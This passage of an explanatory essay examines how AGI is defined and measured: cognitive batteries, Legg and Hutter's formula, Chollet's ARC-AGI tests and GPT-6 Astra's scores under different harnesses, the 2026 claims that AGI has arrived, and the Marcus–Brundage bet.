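The list draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as on intelligence tests. Attention and metacognition have their own headings, but mathematics and writing no longer do. Speed is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

Testers first give a system a varied set of private tasks for each faculty, and an independent party checks the tasks and results. A representative sample of adults then does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty, which gives a profile of its abilities. For example, a system might beat 95% of people at reasoning but only 20% at social cognition.

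This is more informative than a total of 57%, and it includes the human results that the earlier battery lacked. Burnell and colleagues interpret profiles cautiously. A system below the human median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. Even a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

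Few people are likely to score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. Human abilities are correlated, so the real proportion must be higher. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it would be about one in eleven. A system that beat the median person on every faculty would therefore have a better-rounded profile than most people in the sample.

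The averaging problem remains on a smaller scale, because testers still have to combine many tasks into one score for each faculty. The framework also can't yet be used to settle arguments about current systems. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three hypothetical profiles and acknowledge large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also say researchers still need to establish how a weakness in each faculty affects performance in real tasks.

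### Do human abilities fit machines?

CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people. A machine need not have the same abilities, and a test that measures one thing in a person may measure something else in a machine. Repeating a list of digits is a good test of a person's working memory because the person has to keep the digits in mind, but a language model still has them in the text it is reading. In people, working memory and reasoning tend to go together, but GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text and zero for reasoning.

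Some researchers have looked for a general factor in AI by treating models as if they were people taking an intelligence test. Krakauer describes an analysis by Ilić and Gignac in which one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that this analysis covered 591 models and 12 tests. Krakauer's own study found that one factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. This could mean that AI abilities are becoming more specialised, but Krakauer treats the result as provisional because the first group contained eight models and the second four.

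A strong general factor would not prove that models have something like human intelligence. Later models have more computing power and training data, so they tend to do better at everything, and this alone makes their scores rise together. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* similarly argues that factor analysis in general shows which scores go together but does not identify the mechanism. *Defining Intelligence* concludes that the evidence so far supports "artificial achievement and expertise" better than artificial intelligence. On this view, a high score may reflect what a model has learned from its training data more than how well it would cope with something new.

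Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a definition has to start with humans because they are the only existing example of general intelligence. To guard against memorised answers, they advise testers to reword questions and add similar new ones. This helps to show that a model can really do a task, but not that the task requires the same ability from a model as from a person.

The objection is weaker if the battery is only a checklist. A system that can't remember last week's conversation lacks something an educated adult has, whether or not memory is a separate factor inside the machine. Aguilera Briones points out that psychologists settled on the ten-part structure before the dispute about AI, so a company can't choose the abilities to suit its product. The objection is much stronger when people use the score to predict how a system will do at work. In people, decades of evidence connect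 such tests with job performance, but nobody can assume without checking that the connection holds for AI.

### When tools stand in for memory

Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory storage, even though agents can save notes and search them later. They call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover a weakness. For instance, an agent can keep a whole project in the text it is reading, but they argue that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. They also think that searching documents is no substitute for a memory that changes with experience.

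*A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the test is arbitrary about which uses of a strength to cover a weakness count as contortions. The test treats notes as a contortion but allows GPT-5 to write out its reasoning before answering, which also uses a strength, writing, to cover a weakness in logic. The post gives the example of an imaginary AI made of four parts that are stupid separately but intelligent together. It argues that testers who switch off parts of a system could fail something that is obviously an AGI.

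The post is right that cost and inefficiency are poor reasons to exclude a tool, since computing power gets cheaper and slow memory is still memory. But Hendrycks and colleagues make a better argument when they claim that notes fail over long periods, because testers can check that claim. Testers could give an agent a month of work with frequent corrections, then see whether it applies them to new cases without a reminder. If it does, it seems wrong to give it a score of zero because it stored the corrections in a file.

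Burnell and colleagues, who would test a system together with its tools, come closer to this approach. They judge memory by how well a system keeps track of information, regardless of how the information is stored. They want testers to decide which tools to allow for each test rather than allow all of them, because a system that looks up the date of a battle on the internet shows that it can search but gives no evidence about its memory.

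Whether a model is allowed to use notes can affect its score more than years of progress in the models. If GPT-5 with a notebook earned 3 of the 10 points for long-term memory storage, its AGI score would rise only from 57% to 60%. On Fourati's measure, the same notebook would raise its score by about 30 percentage points, compared with a 17-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

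## Definitions based on how efficiently a system learns

Most items in a battery of mental tests measure what a system can already do. Some researchers think a better measure of intelligence is how well a system copes with something new. A trainee knows far less than an experienced accountant but may master a new tax system sooner, and these definitions are meant to capture that difference. Because they define intelligence, anyone who uses them to define AGI must also say how intelligent a system has to be, and the threshold is usually the intelligence of a person.

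### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, and Marcus Hutter gave a mathematical definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, including a person or an animal. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, as a game does when it shows the new position and awards points. The formula is

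Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment. The sum, Σ, covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
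- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose there were only two environments: a board game and an alternating game, which rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its last one. The shortest program for the alternating game is 5 bits long, and the shortest for the board game is 10 bits long (real programs would be much longer). The alternating game then counts 32 times as much as the board game.

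| Agent | Reward in the alternating game (weight 1/32) | Reward in the board game (weight 1/1,024) | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0252 |
| Board-game specialist | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0072 |

The specialist plays the board game perfectly but gets less than a third of the generalist's score. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a simple program that records which actions have earned rewards.

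They justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The weights favour agents that try the simple explanation first. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. Occam's razor does seem a weak basis for the weights, because preferring simple explanations can be sensible even if success in simple environments is not the main part of intelligence.

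Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly. Finding K requires showing that no shorter program describes the environment, but some programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. The sum also has infinitely many terms. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a practical test, which can only estimate the score.

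The result also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for the board game, the board game's program might take 5 bits and the alternating game's 10. The specialist would then score higher, 0.0314 to 0.0070, although neither agent had changed. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but they acknowledged that nobody had found an elegant solution to the problem.

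They defend an uncomputable definition by comparing intelligence with randomness. If "random" meant passing a particular set of tests, someone could build an obviously regular sequence that passed them all. They would rather define the ideal and keep improving the tests. This defends the formula well as theory, but a forecaster still needs a test that somebody can run.

### Chollet's alternative

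In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) objects to measuring all intelligence on a universal scale because, he argues, human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. He would therefore compare AI with people on tasks that matter to people.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. For a single task, the core of his formula is

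skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the test requires something the system could not carry over from its training. The full formula averages over many tasks and gives valuable ones more weight.

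Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 at an unfamiliar card game, so an opponent might notice no difference between them. The first starts with priors of 0.2, gains experience of 0.3 from a few games, and then faces hands quite unlike those it has seen, with a difficulty of 0.5. Its score is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.8. The second has the same priors but plays millions of games. It learns slowly and needs the same lessons repeatedly, so its experience comes to 7.8. By the end it has seen nearly every kind of hand, which cuts the difficulty to 0.05. Its score is 0.8 × 0.05 / (0.2 + 7.8), or 0.005.

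Chollet argues that a program with unlimited practice data could master any video game just by storing a vast table of situations and looking up the nearest match. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of more than 100 characters, and non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release.

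The formula counts only information relevant to the task, so it does not penalise large amounts of training as such. If a language model is tested on a new card game, having practised on thousands of similar games lowers its score a great deal, while having read about medieval farming hardly lowers it.

Chollet's formula also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. He offers it as a guide for designing tests and says it is not the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the intuitive idea of intelligence reduces entirely to it.

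That doubt is reasonable because, as Legg and Hutter point out, a child may learn very quickly and still be unable to do many things an adult can. For a tax return due tomorrow, an accountant is more useful than a child who learns twice as fast. On Chollet's definition, a system that had slowly learned to do every existing job might not count as AGI, even though it would transform the economy.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

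Chollet published his definition with a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In one puzzle, a diagonal line grows until it hits a red obstacle and then bounces off. The solver gets a new starting grid, with the line and the obstacle in different places, and has to draw the result with every cell correct.

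The puzzles contain no words or cultural symbols. They rely on ideas that some developmental psychologists think people are born with, including that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small collections can be counted. This keeps the priors roughly equal across test-takers, who all see the same few examples. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved, so it is a proxy for Chollet's formula, not a calculation of it.

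Progress was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved 20% of the private puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the best score was still around 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up basic language models more than 10,000-fold in the meantime. Models that write out their reasoning then did much better. Data Phoenix reports that OpenAI's o3 scored nearly 76% in December 2024, and over 85% with more computing power.

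ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles have the same format as those in ARC-AGI-1 but require more steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes to solve each one instead of 30 seconds. ARC Prize (2025) reported that language models that don't write out their reasoning scored 0%, while reasoning systems scored in the single digits. According to The Decoder, one prize-winning program scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but 3% on ARC-AGI-2. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

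Developers may have given models some of this skill through training data. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes how a company could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received the grids as numbers. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC's colour code does, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it does not show how much of the score came from practice.

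### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, 110 of which are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

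The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the system takes compared with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 would get 1%. A system that beats the baseline can earn a small bonus. Later levels count for more, and testers stop a system once it has used five times the typical human number of actions. A total of 25% could therefore mean that the system finished every game with twice as many actions as people need, or that it completed only some of the levels.

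ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. A typical person might not be able to solve all of them. The baseline for each level also comes only from players who finished that level, so a score of 100% is a higher standard than the performance of an average member of the public.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best AI score was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and a test version of Grok 4.20 0.10%. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both results are for semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish but uses to test models over the internet.

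With OpenAI's features and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about 52% fewer actions per level on average. Once leading models have worked out how a game behaves, they generally play it about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it succeeded.

This is efficiency in actions only. Reasoning between moves does not count, so a system can think for as long as its budget allows. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Cost was the foundation's first measure of efficiency for ARC-AGI-2, and by that measure Astra is still far less efficient than a person.

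### Model or harness?

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from the same model, but it was also run at different reasoning settings. ARC Prize's full results separate the effect of those settings from that of the other difference.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
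| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness matters more than the amount of reasoning. Astra does better at its worst reasoning setting with OpenAI's features than at its best on the standard harness.

The main difference between the harnesses is memory. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

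This is a strong argument for the 99.9% figure, because the human testers had their ordinary memories. But before the release, the foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed memory among the abilities the games would require. If the harness manages the memory, someone judging the model alone can fairly say it had help with part of the test.

Yet even the standard harness contributes something to a model's score, because some program has to show the model the grid, pass on its moves and return its notes. It is more useful to distinguish general help from help with a particular task. ARC Prize's March paper gives a clear example of task-specific help, a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed using three of the public games. On a variant of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another, the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness contained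 ideas that a person had supplied, and these suited only some of the games.

The Provider Adapter looks much more like general help. It improved Astra's results on games that were not public, and OpenAI says the two changed settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. This covers the harness but not the training data, so it doesn't rule out training on similar games.

A harness can also let a model write its own tools. In a separate test, ARC Prize gave Astra the ability to run code, and Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players could not run code.

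Astra's 99.9% score is the better measure of whether an AI system can learn these games as efficiently as people, because people will use the whole system. The 62.7% score from the standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model runs under the same conditions. OpenAI's announcement lists Astra's 99.9% beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its footnote describes the changed settings only for Astra. The table therefore probably exaggerates how much of Astra's lead comes from the model.

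In March, ARC Prize excluded special harnesses from its official leaderboard, arguing that a future AGI should not need task-specific help. It also predicted that companies would build the best general ideas from outside harnesses into their products. This had already happened with written-out reasoning, which began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3 before OpenAI built it into o1. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses and labels them separately. The change is consistent with the foundation's original position, since its main objection was to test-specific help.

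It still excludes results from unrestricted harnesses on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a self-reported score of 100.0% from July 2026, before Astra's release. The public games are easier, and developers can study them in advance. ARC Prize has published a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves, which involves no learning.

### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

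ARC Prize would call a system AGI if it could learn any skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do. Astra has met the efficiency standard on one set of games, but the definition covers any skill. The foundation points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. By contrast, someone who takes over a failing school has to decide what success means, and may wait years to find out whether a change worked. ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

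These are good reasons, but they also apply to the low scores in March, when ARC Prize said that its official leaderboard should help the public judge how close leading models were to human-level general intelligence. If 99.9% on narrow games does not mean that AGI is almost here, 0.50% did not mean that it was very far away. A low score can show that a system lacks an ability that people have, but not how many other abilities are missing or how long they will take to develop.

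Aguilera Briones raises a related objection, that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Answering this requires testing whether scores predict success on other kinds of tasks. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had shown this for his puzzles, and suggested studying it once AI systems could solve them. Enough systems can now solve them for such a study to be possible.

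### New tests and moving goalposts

Chollet argues that skill at a task such as chess is weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person has to learn it with a mind that could have learned many other things. A machine can reach the same skill in a way that is useless for anything else. This is his reply to AI researchers' long-standing complaint that critics move the goalposts by saying, whenever a program does something that used to require intelligence, that it isn't really thinking.

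The history of ARC-AGI mostly supports the view that new versions correct a poor measure. In 2019, Chollet listed the weaknesses of his first puzzles, including possible shortcuts and the lack of interaction. He suggested letting solvers test their ideas and scoring each solver by how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 is close to that proposal, so its designers did not invent interaction as an excuse after AI had solved the puzzles. They also did not promise that a high score would mean AGI and then withdraw the promise.

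But there is some truth in the complaint. In 2019 Chollet expected that a human-level solver of his puzzles could learn a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called this highly speculative. ARC Prize also deliberately looks for tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, so AI systems score low on each new version at first. Designers could probably keep finding such tasks long after AI had taken over most work. If AGI requires that nobody can find one, a single odd weakness could postpone it indefinitely. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and humans as "definitionally a moving target". That definition is useful for guiding research, but not for setting the terms of a bet.

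The best evidence of general learning would be a system's first score on a new test, before its developers have had a chance to prepare for it. If systems that have mastered ARC-AGI-3 score close to the human baseline on their first attempt at its successor, it will be hard to argue that they learned only one kind of game. A drop like the one in 2025, from 53.5% to 3%, would suggest that much of their skill was specific to the old format.

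This comparison works only if the successor is also easy for ordinary people. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Both are important, but very few people can design a better AI model. A system that failed such a test might still be able to learn anything a typical adult can, and using the result to deny that it was AGI would replace the original standard with a harder one.

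## The claims of 2026 that AGI has arrived

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, the company's president and the head of Nvidia, its main chip supplier, both said that AGI was here. In a February comment in the journal Nature, the academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks had already argued, in more detail than either executive, that the language models of the time had general intelligence "by reasonable standards".

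### The argument in Nature

The argument has four steps, going by Erika Johnson's account for the University of California and the extracts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It needs breadth, meaning ability in areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each.
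2. Individual humans have general intelligence, although nobody is perfect or can do everything. A machine therefore doesn't have to be perfect or do everything either. It also doesn't have to work like a brain or surpass people.
3. People judge each other's intelligence from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. The same kind of evidence should count for machines.
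4. Current language models supply this evidence, and more of it than we ask of people.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for the fourth step into tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, enough to pass a Turing test. Another group at the University of California San Diego reported in March 2025 that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program and had to pick the person, so the real people won only 27% of the time. (The researchers had told the model to adopt a humanlike persona. It did much worse without that instruction.)

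The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. Chen and colleagues think leading models have met the first two tiers. They do not require the third, superhuman tier for AGI, because it consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs that very few humans could make.

### Is behaviour enough?

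The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputed the third step in a comment on Daily Nous. He argued that a large enough look-up table could in principle answer anything a judge typed, but nobody would call the table intelligent, so intelligence must involve more than giving good answers.

Nobody could build such a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible requests of 20 tokens, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter because he only needs the table to be conceivable. That is fair if the question is what "intelligence" means. But Chen and colleagues are also making a claim about evidence, and the size does matter to that claim. A model that correctly answers questions nobody has asked before can't be reading the answers from a table, so its success is evidence of some more interesting process.

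Maudlin has a better argument, that how much a performance proves depends on what people already know. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, a humanlike answer from a language model is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a person, because engineers trained the model on enormous amounts of human writing. This seems right and is a good reason to test models on new problems and reworded questions, but it gives weaker support to Maudlin's conclusion that no performance could ever be enough evidence of intelligence by itself.

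### Their answers to other objections

Chen and colleagues accept that language models do not form independent goals or act unprompted, but deny that intelligence requires these abilities. They compare the models to an Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers, but only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter, considered this argument hasty, because a generally intelligent system may need to form new goals in new situations and adapt as it pursues them. Whether an oracle could count as AGI depends on the definition. OpenAI's charter restricts the term to "highly autonomous systems", which excludes an oracle, however good its answers.

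They call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias, and point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story replied that their own definition refers to what humans can do, so critics can fairly include human abilities such as controlling one's movements. They could easily fix this by limiting their definition to tasks a person can do through a screen and keyboard.

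They respond to the objection that models invent facts by pointing out that people also have false memories and state them confidently. One commenter answered that a philosophy professor can say roughly which subjects they know less well, whereas a language model's mistakes are hard to predict. This is a stronger objection than a count of errors, because people who know their weak spots can look things up. Testers can also measure how predictable a model's mistakes are by asking how confident it is in its answers before marking them.

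Critics often add that children learn from far fewer examples than models do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one. The two would be equal at chess, but the fast learner would probably be ahead if both took up an unfamiliar game. The reply therefore works for definitions based on the skills a system already has, but not for Chollet's, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires new ones.

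Their answer about world models is that a system has one if it can predict what would happen under different circumstances. This standard is useful because a model can fail it, as the one that learned New York taxi routes did when researchers forced it to take detours.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) raises a different objection, that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The second phrase has acquired meanings of its own. A seven-year-old has general intelligence in the everyday sense, but a machine with only a seven-year-old's abilities would fall short of nearly every definition of AGI that compares machines with adults. Chen and colleagues make a good case that language models have the kind of broad, flexible ability that leads us to call people intelligent. Someone could accept this and still deny that the models of early 2026 were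 AGI in the sense that most forecasts use.

### What Brockman and Huang said

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, given shortly before the launch, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected it to arrive at a moment everyone would recognise. He thought that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

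Brockman sounded more certain at the press briefing on September 3. "I think we're there," he said, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), though he left readers to decide for themselves. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) also presents this as his personal belief. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to the old agreement with Microsoft. He instead called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes.

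News reports disagree about whether Brockman defined AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says he used "systems generally smarter than humans" and attributes that wording to OpenAI's charter. The charter refers to economically valuable work, as Information Age notes, and the "smarter" wording comes from a separate OpenAI definition. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which examined the claims a week after the launch, concludes that Brockman specified no definition, test or threshold. That fits his published remarks better than The Next Web's account does.

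He came closest to a definition in the Stratechery interview, where he said the real question was whether a system operates as one would expect of "a real AI", something that can learn from people and adapt to their needs. He regarded the mechanism as a detail, so notes in a file would count as memory as much as changes to the model's parameters would. This answers one of the disputes about harnesses, but he did not specify the tasks, the comparator or the pass mark.

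Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was blunter, writing on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived" and that 400,000 more graphics processors were coming online next. He did not define AGI. The Next Web points out that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. OpenAI's official launch posts listed test results and did not use the term.

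This was Huang's second declaration of the year. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI,’* (Kahn, 2026) covers the first, in March. Huang meant something more specific in March, that an AI could run a $1 billion company, though not Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026). He pointed to the success of OpenClaw, an agent, and imagined agents that design online influencers or run digital communities.

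That is a modest standard for AGI, because one popular product can make a company worth $1 billion. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for that much in 2012. An agent might launch a hit app, partly by luck, and still be unable to do most of the jobs in an ordinary office. The March version does at least describe an event that someone could watch for. TechSpot also reports that, on an earnings call in August, Huang called the milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, though most people would call a system narrow if it were general only for certain tasks.

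### Marcus's reply and the ten tasks

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as writing that Huang's post offered "no evidence and no definitions" and tried to take over "a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, Fortune (2026) reports. Huang clearly had one, which does not make his claim false, but he gave readers nothing they could check.

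Marcus, on the other hand, had agreed to a list of tasks in December 2024, when he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident for the bet to be worth taking on financial grounds alone. An early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, from January 2025, shows 54 forecasters giving him a 17% chance.

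A panel of judges will decide the bet. A task counts if AI could feasibly do it with modest resources; the suggested amount is $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

The judges do not appear to have ruled on any task yet. The right-hand column is therefore an estimate from public evidence.

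| Task | State of the evidence in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarise and discuss it accurately | Unclear. Models can process long videos, but this needs a test of its own. |
| 2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met. Leading models can take in a whole novel and discuss it in detail. |
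| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality, without obvious inventions | Close, if the system checks each fact against its sources. |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Partly met. Astra did very well on the small games of ARC-AGI-3, but most commercial games are much more complicated. |
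| 5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Close. Software can check that every case exists, but lawyers would have to judge the argument. |
| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language | Long enough, but not bug-free. In February 2026 Anthropic's agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines, which had known faults. |
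| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Not met. There is no generally accepted example. |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Not met, for the same reason. |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Possible. OpenAI has announced a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, but it needs independent confirmation. |
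| 10. Translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that software can verify | Close. OpenAI says Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, but the proposed test requires 20 successes in 20 papers from different areas. |

Strict judges might accept only the novels. Generous ones could accept seven tasks, the first six and the tenth, or eight if they also counted the Navier–Stokes proof as a paradigm-shifting discovery. The result therefore depends heavily on how the judges interpret words such as "reliably" and "paradigm-shifting".

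### Do the tasks demand too much?

Forrester complains that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Marcus and Brundage partly agree. By their count, four tasks are what one might expect of ordinary adults, two require expert ability, and four reach the limits of what the most proficient humans can do. They drew the list from two earlier essays by Marcus, one giving criteria for AGI and the other for intelligence on a par with leading humans.

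Some people have met even the literary standards. Norman Mailer won Pulitzer Prizes for fiction and non-fiction. Larry McMurtry won one for a novel and later shared an Oscar for a screenplay. But to pass, a single system must have many talents. A person who could do the first six tasks would be a decent lawyer and an exceptional programmer, and would still have to do two of the last four. Someone could conceivably do all this, but it is hard to think of anyone who has.

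Reliably writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code sounds routine, but it may be the most superhuman of the tasks. Suppose that testing misses one of a very careful programmer's mistakes per 1,000 lines on average, and that mistakes occur at random. A program of 10,000 lines then contains ten mistakes on average, and the chance that it contains none is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A human expert would therefore fail to do the task "reliably". The judges could interpret the rule more leniently, but then they would be setting a new standard.

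So the charge is right about the list as a whole. That doesn't make it a bad bet, because Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that fewer would prove its absence. Passing all ten would be an excellent reason to believe Huang, but failing three tells us little, since nearly every human would fail three as well. The first six tasks would be a fairer test of a claim of AGI than all ten, if the programming task allowed the bugs that professionals leave behind.

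Forrester also points out that before Marcus turned to the bet, he had helped write a definition of AGI, the battery of ten mental abilities by Hendrycks and colleagues. Astra's total score on that battery would have been a better answer to Huang, but no one had published it.

### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

The AGI Society took a broader approach and set Astra's results beside the tests that researchers have proposed over several decades. Many of these are unlike anything in a company's launch table:

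- The Lovelace Test asks whether a system can create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it.
- The Piaget–MacGyver Room presents a system with problems that testers improvise from the objects in a room.
- The Wozniak Coffee Test sends a robot into an unfamiliar home to make coffee.
- The Robot Student Test has a machine enrol at a university and earn a degree.
- Nilsson's Employment Test asks whether machines could do the jobs that people do for a living.

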